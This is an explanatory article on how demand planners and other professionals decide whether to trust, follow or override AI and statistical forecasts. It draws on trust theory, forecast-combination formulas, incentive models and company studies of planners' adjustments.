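# How planners and other professionals trust, follow and override AI recommendations

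## The planner, the recommendation and the final decision

A demand planner at a retailer or manufacturer decides how much of each product the company should expect to sell. Forecasting software first fills in a number for every product, and the planner leaves most of the numbers as they are and changes some. If a warehouse is full of unsold barbecues weeks later, or a shelf stood empty over a holiday weekend, colleagues ask the planner to explain. Doctors who read a scan alongside an algorithm's diagnosis and caseworkers who see a computed risk score next to a report of child neglect are in a similar position.

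A planner may have thousands of forecasts to make each week. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied four British-based companies. At one, a national retailer, four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. That is about 6,500 per person, or roughly 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week without meetings. They changed about 8% of the forecasts. By contrast, forecasters at a food manufacturer in the same study changed 91%, and a pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours.

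### From sales history to an order

Planners track products by stock-keeping unit, or SKU. Each SKU is one distinct product, so the half-liter and one-liter bottles of the same lemonade are two SKUs. Demand forecasting means estimating how many units of an SKU customers will want in a coming day, week or month. Replenishment means using that estimate to decide how many units to order. If the forecast for next week is 100 units, and the shop has 30 in stock and wants a reserve of 20 in case demand exceeds the forecast, the order is 90.

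Forecasts and orders are both recommendations that a system proposes and a person may accept or change. Changing the recommended number is an adjustment. The term "override" is broader and also covers rejecting a recommendation that isn't a number, such as a diagnosis.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the routine in the same four companies. At the start of each period, the system produces its forecasts. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then meet to review them, using promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock figures and news from customers. There are usually far too many forecasts to discuss one by one, so they concentrate on the key products. The number they agree on is the final forecast.

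The systems in that study used older, statistical methods. A typical one is exponential smoothing, which averages a product's past sales and gives recent weeks more weight. The textbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* explains how machine-learning systems differ. Exponential smoothing handles one product's history at a time. Developers usually train a machine-learning model on many products' histories together, so the forecast for one yogurt depends partly on how all the other products sold. The older methods are also linear, so doubling every number in the history doubles the forecast. A machine-learning model can represent jumps and thresholds. The chapter's simplest example is a decision tree that forecasts 10 for July to September, 2 for December and January, and 7 for the remaining months. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of such trees.

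This flexibility makes the models tend to follow random noise unless they have a great deal of data. People also find them hard to understand and repair, since a change that improves the forecast for one product may worsen the forecast for an apparently unrelated one. The gain in accuracy isn't certain either. Machine-learning methods won M5, a forecasting competition, but plain exponential smoothing did better than 92.5% of the entries. Planners can more or less see where an exponential smoothing forecast comes from by looking at the sales graph, but they can't do this with a model trained on thousands of products, so they have to decide on other grounds whether to believe its forecast.

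*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that lets planners find out in minutes why a demand plan changed, which used to take them about a week. Other AI systems place the orders themselves. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), the best AI agents outperformed human teams running the same supply chain, but agents without added safeguards could order erratically even when demand followed the same path.

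### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is how far the person's final decision follows the recommendation. The two usually go together, but a person can follow a recommendation they distrust or override one they trust.

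A planner who thinks a new system is poor may still rely on it heavily, passing nearly all its forecasts unchanged because there are 6,500 to get through by Friday. A colleague who trusts the system may override its forecast for the flagship product because the sales director wants a bigger number. Lee and See also mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), a workplace study of advertising designers who worked with an AI score for their designs, found that office rules as well as trust shaped how far they relied on it.

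People may not notice that they have accepted a system but not its output. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years. At the start, its managers believed they used their forecasting system extensively, but they produced most of their forecasts with its override facility. A survey that asked whether they trusted the system could easily have missed this.

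Because high reliance is not good in itself, researchers speak of appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They also point out that going along with a highly accurate system does not count as appropriate reliance. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, someone who accepts all 100 without looking gets 90 right but has not shown any ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. A company might reasonably accept that result if its planners would do worse by choosing which recommendations to follow. Demand forecasts are harder to judge because almost none is exactly right, so "right" has to mean something like closer to eventual sales than the number the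 planner would have entered instead.

Algorithm aversion is a well-known form of under-reliance in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgment, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* notes that people tend to forgive an expert's mistake but quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes a similar one. This is a problem in forecasting because demand is noisy and every method errs often. A planner who overrides a forecast with good reason is not showing algorithm aversion, but an observer can't tell the difference without checking whether the planner's forecast or the algorithm's was more accurate.

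Automation bias is the opposite failing, in which people accept a system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The best reason to override a recommendation is private information, meaning relevant information that the professional has and the system lacks. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, gives the example of a call from a customer. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* points out that a person can have such information even where the algorithm predicts better on average. What counts as private depends on the system. Planners have long justified their adjustments by saying that the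 software ignores promotions, but *Human judgment* calls such arguments increasingly outdated, because good models can now include a promotion's discount, length and advertising. A salesperson's sense of a customer's mood is much harder to model.

Fit is how well the system's data, goal and constraints match the work as people do it. A system that recommends 37 units of something the supplier ships only in cases of 24 fits poorly, however accurate its demand forecast. So does software with no place to enter a coming promotion. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) report interviews in which forecasters wanted the software to allow for special factors like promotions and weather, while its designers described the core of the job as exploring data, fitting statistical models and evaluating the forecasts. Poor fit can lead people to override a recommendation even when they accept the system's calculations.

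### Scoring an adjustment

Forecast value added is the change in forecast accuracy caused by a human adjustment. Calculating it requires the system's forecast, the planner's final forecast and actual sales. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 units for a soft drink. The planner has a feeling that it will be a strong week and enters 150. Sales come to 110, so the system's forecast is off by 10 and the planner's by 40.

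Value added = |system forecast − sales| − |final forecast − sales| = 10 − 40 = −30

The planner adjusted in the right direction, since sales beat the forecast. Any entry above 100 and below 120 would have reduced the error, but 150 overshot sales by more than the original forecast had fallen short. An adjustment in the wrong direction increases the error whatever its size. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 article, the statistical forecast is 600, the forecaster raises it to 650 and sales turn out to be 580, so the error grows from 20 to 70.

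Suppose that in another week there is a street festival outside the shop. The planner has seen the posters, but the system has no data on the festival. The forecast is again 100 and the planner again enters 150, but this time the shop sells 145. The adjustment reduces the error from 45 to 5, a value added of 40. The planner made the same adjustment in both weeks, but this time it was based on private information rather than only a feeling.

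Fildes and colleagues divide the change in error by actual sales to compare large products with small ones. By this measure, the bad adjustment above is a loss of 30/110, or about 27%.

Sales vary by chance, so a single week's result is little evidence of whether an adjustment was careless or well founded. Only an average over many adjustments is a useful guide. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of SKUs.

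The score can also mislead when the planner isn't trying to predict the most likely demand. At the British retailer, upward adjustments appeared to raise the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often choosing a safe stock level instead. They might raise a forecast of 500 to 550, for example, because 550 units would cover all but the most extreme demand. Such numbers were bad forecasts, but nobody could say whether they were good stock levels, because the retailer had never worked out how much risk of running out it would accept.

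Orders are harder to evaluate than forecasts. A forecast by itself doesn't affect demand, so one sales figure is enough to evaluate both the system's forecast and the planner's. An order affects how much the shop can sell, because a shop with 100 units in stock cannot sell 110. Evaluating an override of an order therefore requires knowing what would have happened under the system's order, and sales records don't contain that.

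### Why a person still decides

One reason to keep a planner in charge is that the planner may have information the AI lacks. The experiments in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) give this some support. People improved on the AI's order recommendations, and they often departed from them right after a spike in demand. Another reason is accountability. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists responsibility for supply chain decisions shared by several AI agents and several people as an open problem, and having a named planner sign off the number is a simple answer. In some fields the law requires human oversight. A more self-interested reason is that departments want to influence the forecast, because budgets, stock and sales targets depend on it. *Human judgment* observes that relying on a statistical model would take away much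 of that influence.

Whether the arrangement works depends on what makes planners trust a system, when they intervene, and whether intervening helps. These are separate questions, because a planner may distrust a system for a poor reason and still intervene at the right times, or have a good explanation for an adjustment that makes the forecast worse.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when an override should help, given assumptions about what the person and the system each know, but not whether real planners meet those assumptions. Company records show what planners did with their own products and real money at stake, and the records can be very large. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) used 30 million forecasts from one retailer. But a record that a planner changed 100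 to 150 seldom reveals what the planner knew, and it can't show how much would have sold with a different order. Finding that out requires a field experiment, in which the company randomly selects who may override or which products follow the system, and the result may hold only for that company.

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can control what participants know and vary one thing at a time, such as whether they have seen the system make a mistake. The usual weakness is that the participants are novices, as in 20 of the 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

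Interviews and case studies reveal motives, office politics and workarounds that data files don't contain. They are a poor guide to accuracy, and sometimes even to what people do. Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 article cites a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

Studies of doctors and child protection workers can show whether a pattern is specific to planning or occurs wherever people make decisions with a machine's advice. Recommendations in these fields are often harder to score. Planners can check a forecast against sales within weeks, but many recommendations never have an outcome that shows who was right. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) addresses this problem for advice from language models. Legal sources can establish who must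 oversee a system and who is liable when a decision goes wrong, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to show how carefully the overseer reviews the system's output.

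## Theories of trust and of when to override

Psychologists developed the first theories of trust in machines by studying pilots, ship crews and factory operators, long before planners worked with machine-learning forecasts. These theories explain why people rely on a system or refuse to. Statisticians studied how to combine two imperfect forecasts of the same thing, and their solution gives a standard for judging how much weight a planner's view should have in the final forecast.

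### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways in which people mishandle automation. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Both concern the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will affect people's performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A planner who spends the day clearing exceptions the software couldn't handle has such a role, and such roles can lead to both misuse and disuse.

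False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without allowing for how rarely the problem occurs. Suppose a system that warns planners of stockouts catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the products that are fine. If 100 of 10,000 products are about to run out, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the others, so about five warnings in six are false. Planners may then stop reading the warnings, even though the system looked accurate when its designers tested it.

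Misuse depends on workload, on how reliable and consistent the machine is, and on how clearly it shows its current state. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with other tasks missed failures of a highly reliable system, while people who only monitored it caught nearly all of them. Experienced pilots did no better, even when the faults were infrequent.

Parasuraman and Riley don't list complexity as a cause of misuse or disuse, but their account implies that busy planners would misuse a complex forecasting system that is usually right and shows little of its inner state. The same system would fall into disuse if it kept raising false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that large differences between people make it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

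*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) examines how people choose whether to use automation. They may not realize they have a choice, as when a planner doesn't know that the software accepts changes. They may misjudge which option would work better. They may also knowingly choose the worse option, and improving the system's accuracy or explanations would not stop them.

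### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See trace trust in a system to three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A planner might trust a forecast because last quarter's errors were small, because averaging recent sales is a sensible way to forecast milk, or because the company bought the software to prevent empty shelves. A planner who suspects that the company bought it to cut planning jobs may not trust the forecast, even if past errors were small.

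People also infer one kind of information from another. For example, a planner who has seen accurate forecasts for a year may assume the method is sound without ever having looked at it. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly.

Lee and See's theory predicts that trust matters most where people cannot fully understand a complex system, because they need another basis for deciding whether to rely on it. Planners mostly can't check how a machine-learning model reached its forecast, so their trust has to rest on the model's record and stated purpose, and it should be more fragile after an error.

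Trust also depends on the kind of error. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. A planner can correct for a system that always forecasts 15% too high, but would find it harder to correct for one that is usually close and occasionally orders ten times too much, even if its average error is smaller. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply range from 60% to 90%, so no single level of accuracy will secure trust.

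Trust and reliance also affect each other. People who distrust a system don't use it, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to change their minds. This problem should be weaker for forecasts than for automatic orders, because planners can still compare a forecast with sales after overriding it. Trust falls most just after a fault, and part of the effect lingers. An equation that included this lingering effect explained 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on an automatic controller.

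Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual capability. They add that trust needs resolution, meaning it should differ where capability differs. A planner who has the same moderate trust in the forecasts for milk and for summer dresses may trust them the right amount on average and still override the wrong ones.

Lee and See advise designers to show past performance, reveal intermediate results and simplify the algorithms. Simplifying the algorithms can make them less accurate. Suppose a complex system's forecasts miss sales by 20 units on average, a simple system's by 24 and the planner's own by 40. If the planner follows the complex system for half the products and replaces the other forecasts, the average error is 30. If the planner understands the simple system and follows it for 90% of products, the average error is 25.6. The simple system leads to a lower error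 here only because this planner chooses what to override no better than at random. Lee and See leave open how often it is worth giving up accuracy for simplicity, and how far training and better displays could make this unnecessary.

### Measuring how far a person follows advice

Researchers often measure reliance on a number by the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

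Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 200 umbrellas, sees that the system forecasts 150, and settles on 180. The weight on advice is (180 − 200) / (150 − 200) = 0.4. A planner who ignores the system scores 0, and one who adopts its number scores 1. Moving away from the advice, say to 210, gives a negative score.

The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice, and it is undefined when the two are equal. It also requires planners to write down an estimate before seeing the system's. In companies, planners usually see the software's number first, so the measure is mainly a laboratory tool. Whether a weight of 0.4 is good or bad depends on how accurate the planner and the system are, and on whether they make the same mistakes.

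### How much the planner should count

Call the system's forecast A and the planner's independent forecast P. A final forecast that gives the planner a weight of w is

Final forecast = (1 − w)A + wP

so the weight on advice is 1 − w. Let σA and σP be the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors, roughly the size of a typical miss. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the planner's misses are unrelated to the system's and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If neither forecast is biased, the variance of the final forecast's error is

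(1 − w)²σA² + w²σP² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσP

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives

w = (σA² − ρσAσP) / (σA² + σP² − 2ρσAσP)

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Reid and the team of Bates and Granger with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally, developed in the late 1960s. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), their method assumes that the forecasts are unbiased, that the weights add up to one, and that the penalty for an error grows with its square. A planner who habitually adds 10% out of optimism produces biased forecasts, and the company would have to remove the 10% before combining them with others.

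Now take a system with a typical error of 20 units and a planner with a typical error of 40.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the planner | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 19.4 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20.0 | 26.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 17.9 | 28.6 |

A planner who is only half as accurate as the system can still improve the forecast if the two make different mistakes. Combining their forecasts reduces the error only slightly, from 20 to 17.9, and the planner's forecast must get much less weight than the system's. Equal weighting is less accurate than using the system alone, even though it feels fair.

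At a correlation of 0.5, the planner's forecast should get no weight. Suppose the system already makes the best possible use of the sales history and the planner studies the same history. The planner's forecast can then differ from the system's only by noise, so the planner's error is the system's error plus something unrelated to it. The covariance of the two errors is therefore σA², and their correlation is σA²/(σAσP) = σA/σP, here 20/40, which makes the formula's numerator zero. So a planner who uses the same data as the system adds nothing to the forecast, however experienced they are, and one who adjusts for weather or discounts that the model already includes counts them twice. This holds only if the system uses its data well. If a competitor's closure has permanently raised sales but the software still averages in the old weeks, a planner who notices the change can improve the forecast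 from the same graph.

The negative weight in the last row moves the final forecast away from the planner's, so if the system forecasts 100 and the planner 130, the best final forecast is 90. Few managers would accept this, and they would have good statistical reasons. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, correlations between forecast errors are so hard to estimate that methods that ignore them have done better than methods that try to use them. Ignoring correlation in the example would give the planner a weight of 0.2 in every row. If the true correlation were 0.5, this would raise the typical error only from 20 to 21.2.

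People can also get the weights wrong by misjudging themselves. A planner whose typical error is 40 but who believes it is 20 will give the system's estimate and their own equal weight. In a study of fact-checking with AI help, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI's. Lee and See mention an older result in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behavior and performed exactly as well. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists underweighted the AI and ignored the overlap between its information and their own.

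Planners who each give a system's forecast the right weight can still produce a consensus that relies on it too much. Suppose five planners, each with a typical error of 40 and all with independent errors, see the same system forecast. Each correctly gives it a weight of 0.8, so the average of their final forecasts does too, although their five independent opinions together deserve more than half the weight. The average has a typical error of 16.4, whereas the best weighting would reduce it to 13.3. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a correction that moves the average of the AI-assisted forecasts toward or away from the average of the experts' initial forecasts. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecasts were at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unassisted crowd and the assisted crowd. To use the correction, companies would again have to collect planners'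 estimates before showing anyone the system's forecast.

### Broken legs and naive advice weighting

A fixed weight treats every product alike, although planners have more private information about some products than others. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, even if it usually predicts better than the observer. For a planner, the equivalent might be a phone call in which the largest customer cancels a standing order. Meehl thought that such cases were rare and that people would be too quick to believe they had found one.

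Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people use "naive advice weighting", which means they average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. People should instead override by a lot when they have such information (a "broken leg") and otherwise leave the algorithm's number alone.

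Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The planner has no special knowledge about the first but would have guessed 140, and it sells 100. The planner knows about a cancelled order for the second and expects 40, and it sells 40. If the planner always averages the forecast with their own estimate, they enter 120 and 70, and miss by 20 and 30. They have changed the first forecast without a good reason, and changed the second too little even though they had one. No other fixed weighting of the forecast and the planner's estimate would get both products right.

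Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which data the algorithm used but not how it calculated its predictions. This reduced error by 25%, apparently because participants could better tell what the algorithm was missing. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced error by 34%. The products were artificial and the researchers controlled who knew what, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of these effects in a real company. The mechanism is still plausible there, because planners seldom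 get a list of what the software already takes into account.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking a planner for a complete forecast with asking only for the adjustment that the planner's private information justifies. Both methods would lead to the same forecast if people were perfectly consistent. But people add random error whenever they process information, and a complete forecast makes them reprocess data that the algorithm has already handled. Asking only for the adjustment avoids that error, though the advantage shrinks if people judge the private information itself inconsistently. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

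Designers can also change which recommendations people see. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models an algorithm that can recommend one of two actions or make no recommendation to a person who has information it lacks. The algorithm that would make the best decisions alone may not help people most, because some of its recommendations will lead people who were already right to change their decisions. In their experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People using it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone. This is unusual. In a review of 53 articles that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, the assisted person did best in only 16.

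### When the planner takes the blame

So far the planner and the firm have wanted the same thing. Suppose now that a wrong decision costs the firm 100, and that the planner cares about this loss as much as the firm does. Decisions that follow the system are wrong 10% of the time, and overrides are wrong 8% of the time. But when an override is wrong, the planner also faces an unpleasant meeting or a worse appraisal, which matters to them as much as a further loss of 50.

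| | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| Override | 8% × 100 = 8 | 8% × 150 = 12 |

The firm would prefer an override, but the planner prefers to follow the recommendation. The planner will override only if the chance of failure is below 6.7%, since 6.7% of 150 is 10. The firm therefore misses out on every override with a chance of failure between 6.7% and 10%. In the example, any extra blame above 25 would change the planner's choice.

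Blame has this effect only when it differs between the two choices. If failed overrides and failed recommendations both cost the planner an extra 50, the expected cost is 12 for overriding and 15 for following, and the planner overrides as the firm would like. If the extra 50 falls only on planners who follow a bad recommendation, the planner will override even when the override has a 14% chance of failure, which is worse for the firm than following. Managers who want planners to "take ownership" of the forecast could therefore cause too much overriding while trying to correct a reluctance to override.

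A planner who fears blame may follow a system's recommendations while thinking the system is mediocre. The company's records would show high reliance, which could be mistaken for trust. Experiments can distinguish fear of blame from trust by changing who answers for a mistake while keeping the system the same.

The company supplying the advice may have its own interests. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider and a human decision-maker who share the losses from errors. The human can review a case before deciding, but review has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only when the human is sufficiently unsure. The provider therefore does best with advice that moves the human's belief to the point where review starts or stops, even if this hides fine differences between cases. Two cases that call for opposite immediate actions can get the same advice.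 The provider has then chosen a vague recommendation for commercial reasons, and a planner with more technical skill could not make it clearer.

### How following changes with frequency

Most of these models treat each decision separately. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, instead let the chance that a person follows a recommendation depend on earlier recommendations. Their main example is a judge who sees a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

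In their exposure model, the judge becomes more likely to follow the score as the share of past cases with a score rises, because people like to decide consistently. In a simple version, the judge ignores the score until that share passes a threshold and always follows it afterwards. With a threshold of 60%, a trial with scores in half the cases would show no effect, while full deployment would change every decision in which the judge and the score disagree. In their capacity model, the judge responds less as the system flags more cases as high risk, because the judge has limited capacity to act on them. In their low-trust model, the judge responds less after seeing more wrong predictions.

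Cutting the number of alerts could increase planners' attention to the remaining ones, even if every alert was correct. Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms doesn't imply this, because it explains inattention by the errors rather than the number of alerts. Raji and Liu used data from an existing court experiment to simulate how far such habits of attention could distort an experiment's result. They did not show that judges have these habits.

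### Judging a recommendation before the outcome

A planner has to decide on this week's forecast before seeing any sales figures. If a language model recommends supplier A over supplier B, nobody will ever see how the supplier the company rejects would have done. Vardi and Sedoc suggest asking how widely the recommendation holds up, which they call its epistemic warrant.

Planners can test a recommendation's warrant by putting variations of the question to the model. The first test repeats the original question to see if the answer stays the same. The second changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the suppliers. If the answer changes in either test, the recommendation has no warrant. The third test makes the situation more specific, for example by adding that the orders are small or the goods perishable. If the answer changes here, the recommendation has conditional warrant,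 and the planner should find out which version of the situation applies. The last test uses broader or related situations to distinguish basic from strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc checked the method on 40 questions that experts had already grouped by strength of warrant. For all six language models tested, the average rating rose or stayed level from each group to the next, and a statistical test confirmed the trend for five. In a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed with each other more about recommendations with stronger warrant. The ratings also contained information that the model's stated confidence did not.

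A recommendation can have warrant without being accurate, so a model with a stable bias toward large suppliers could pass every test. The method is better at identifying recommendations that people shouldn't rely on than at proving that they should rely on the others. Vardi and Sedoc also built their tests for choices between two options, so a planner would have to adapt them before using them on a numerical forecast, such as 150 umbrellas.

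### Predictions that data can test

The combination formula is the easiest to test, because companies often already have the data. *Forecast combinations* describes how an ordinary regression can estimate the best weights. For adjustments, an analyst would regress the system's error (sales minus the system's forecast) on the planner's adjustment (the planner's final number minus the system's forecast). A slope of 1 means the adjustments were the right size on average. A slope of 0.5 means the planner should have halved them, and a slope of 0 means they contained no useful information.

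Naive advice weighting is harder to detect in such records because they rarely show when the planner had private information. An experimenter can give people that information and check whether it changes how much weight they put on advice. Testing Raji and Liu's exposure model requires a trial that gives some people recommendations in most of their cases and others in only a few. The usual design randomly shows or hides the recommendation in each case for the same person, so it cannot reveal the effect of exposure.

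Testing Lee and See's prediction about complexity requires two systems that are equally accurate but differ in how easily people can understand them. If the complex system is also more accurate, as it often is in practice, people could rely on it more because of its better record. Researchers also have to measure trust separately from reliance, for example by asking people about it. If they infer trust from planners following the system, no result could contradict the claim that trust leads planners to follow it.

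## Company records of planners' adjustments

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from the four British-based companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners had adjusted more than 12,000 of the forecasts. On average, the adjustments increased accuracy at every company except the retailer, whose forecasters often entered a safe stock level instead of the sales they expected.

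### Upward and downward adjustments

These averages hide a large difference between raising a forecast and lowering it. The 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues gives the errors as percentages of actual sales:

| Adjustment | Average error, system | Average error, planner | Median error, system | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
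| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' planners reduced both the median and the average error when they lowered forecasts. Raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the average, largely because a few adjustments were extremely inaccurate.

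Part of the difference comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. If sales are 40 units, a forecast of 100 is off by 150% and a forecast of 200 by 400%. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, so a bad upward adjustment can raise the average error far more than a bad downward one.

Counting how often adjustments went in the wrong direction avoids this problem, and upward adjustments still did worse. At the manufacturers, 34% of them went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward adjustments. The planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to raise, since the system's forecasts for those products were typically about 10% too low. But the planners' increases left them typically about 9% too high. Increases half as large would have removed most of the bias.

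Large adjustments went in the right direction more often than small ones. At the manufacturers, the larger half of the upward adjustments went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. For downward adjustments the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a good reason to make a large adjustment, because senior managers will notice if it fails. Some small adjustments may show only that somebody has looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and accept the later ones.

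Forbidding small adjustments may not make forecasts more accurate. Fildes and colleagues tested such a rule on held-back data by cancelling the smaller half of all adjustments. The average error on the manufacturers' upward adjustments rose slightly, from 42.5% to 45.1%, because most of the harm to accuracy had come from large increases. Small adjustments may still not be worth the planners' time.

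According to Fildes and Goodwin, the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and would have reduced it by over 20 points if planners had only been allowed to lower forecasts. The second figure appears to be an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the forecasts the planners adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban on increases unrealistic for most companies, since planners sometimes know about a promotion that the system's forecast does not account for.

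The contrast between increases and decreases also appears when planners adjust forecasts from an AI system. At the large European retailer that Khosrowabadi and colleagues studied, planners often made large increases, many of which were inaccurate. Large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate. In a 2025 analysis of six pooled studies, Fildes and colleagues again found that upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when large.

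The usual explanation is optimism. Planners hear about a promotion from sales and marketing colleagues who expect it to succeed, and they share the enthusiasm. Fildes and colleagues found that at the manufacturers, 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction. This is evidence against another explanation, that planners are right about the promotion but the extra sales arrive a month late. If that were so, very few of the following month's increases should have been in the wrong direction.

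Limited stock may also make downward adjustments look better than they are. Suppose a planner lowers a forecast from 100 to 60, so the shop stocks only 60 units. It can't sell more than 60, even if customers wanted 100, and the records will show a perfect adjustment. Upward adjustments don't benefit in the same way, because extra stock seldom creates extra customers. This problem should be smaller at companies that hold a large reserve of stock, and it can't explain why planners raised so many forecasts that were already high enough.

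### What planners respond to

The grocery retailer's data consisted of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider, each for one SKU in one store on one day in 2019. Khosrowabadi and colleagues combined them with data on products, weather and holidays. They asked what led planners to adjust a forecast and what distinguished good adjustments from bad ones.

For each question, the researchers first used a random forest to predict what the planners did and how well it worked. The more a factor improves these predictions, the more likely it is to be a driver. A random forest doesn't easily show how the factors combine, so they also used a single decision tree, where one branch might contain expensive fresh products on discount. Neither method proves causation. If the company gives its most active planners the expensive products, price will predict adjustments even if planners ignore it.

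*Trust the machine! Enhancing cooperation of AI and human planners* (2022), a press release from Kühne Logistics University, where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners adjusted about 5% of forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in whether planners intervened, and they paid more attention to very expensive products. Only half of their adjustments improved the forecast, and on average the adjustments did not improve accuracy.

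A planner who makes large changes needs some information to achieve a success rate of 50%. Suppose a forecast of 100 is as likely to be too high as too low. Raising it to 200 improves it only if sales exceed 150, which will happen much less than half the time if the planner picks products at random. To the extent that the retailer's planners made large changes, they probably knew something useful about the products they chose, but the losses from their bad adjustments cancelled the gains from the good ones.

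One reason for the bad adjustments was double counting. Khosrowabadi says in the press release that planners overcompensated for effects, like weather or a discount, that the AI's forecast already included. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 tubs of ice cream on a Saturday, and the AI forecasts 150 because the weekend will be hot. The planner also expects the heat to raise sales by half, and so changes 150 to 225. If the shop sells 150, the planner's forecast is 75 tubs too high, even though the planner was right about how much the heat would raise sales.

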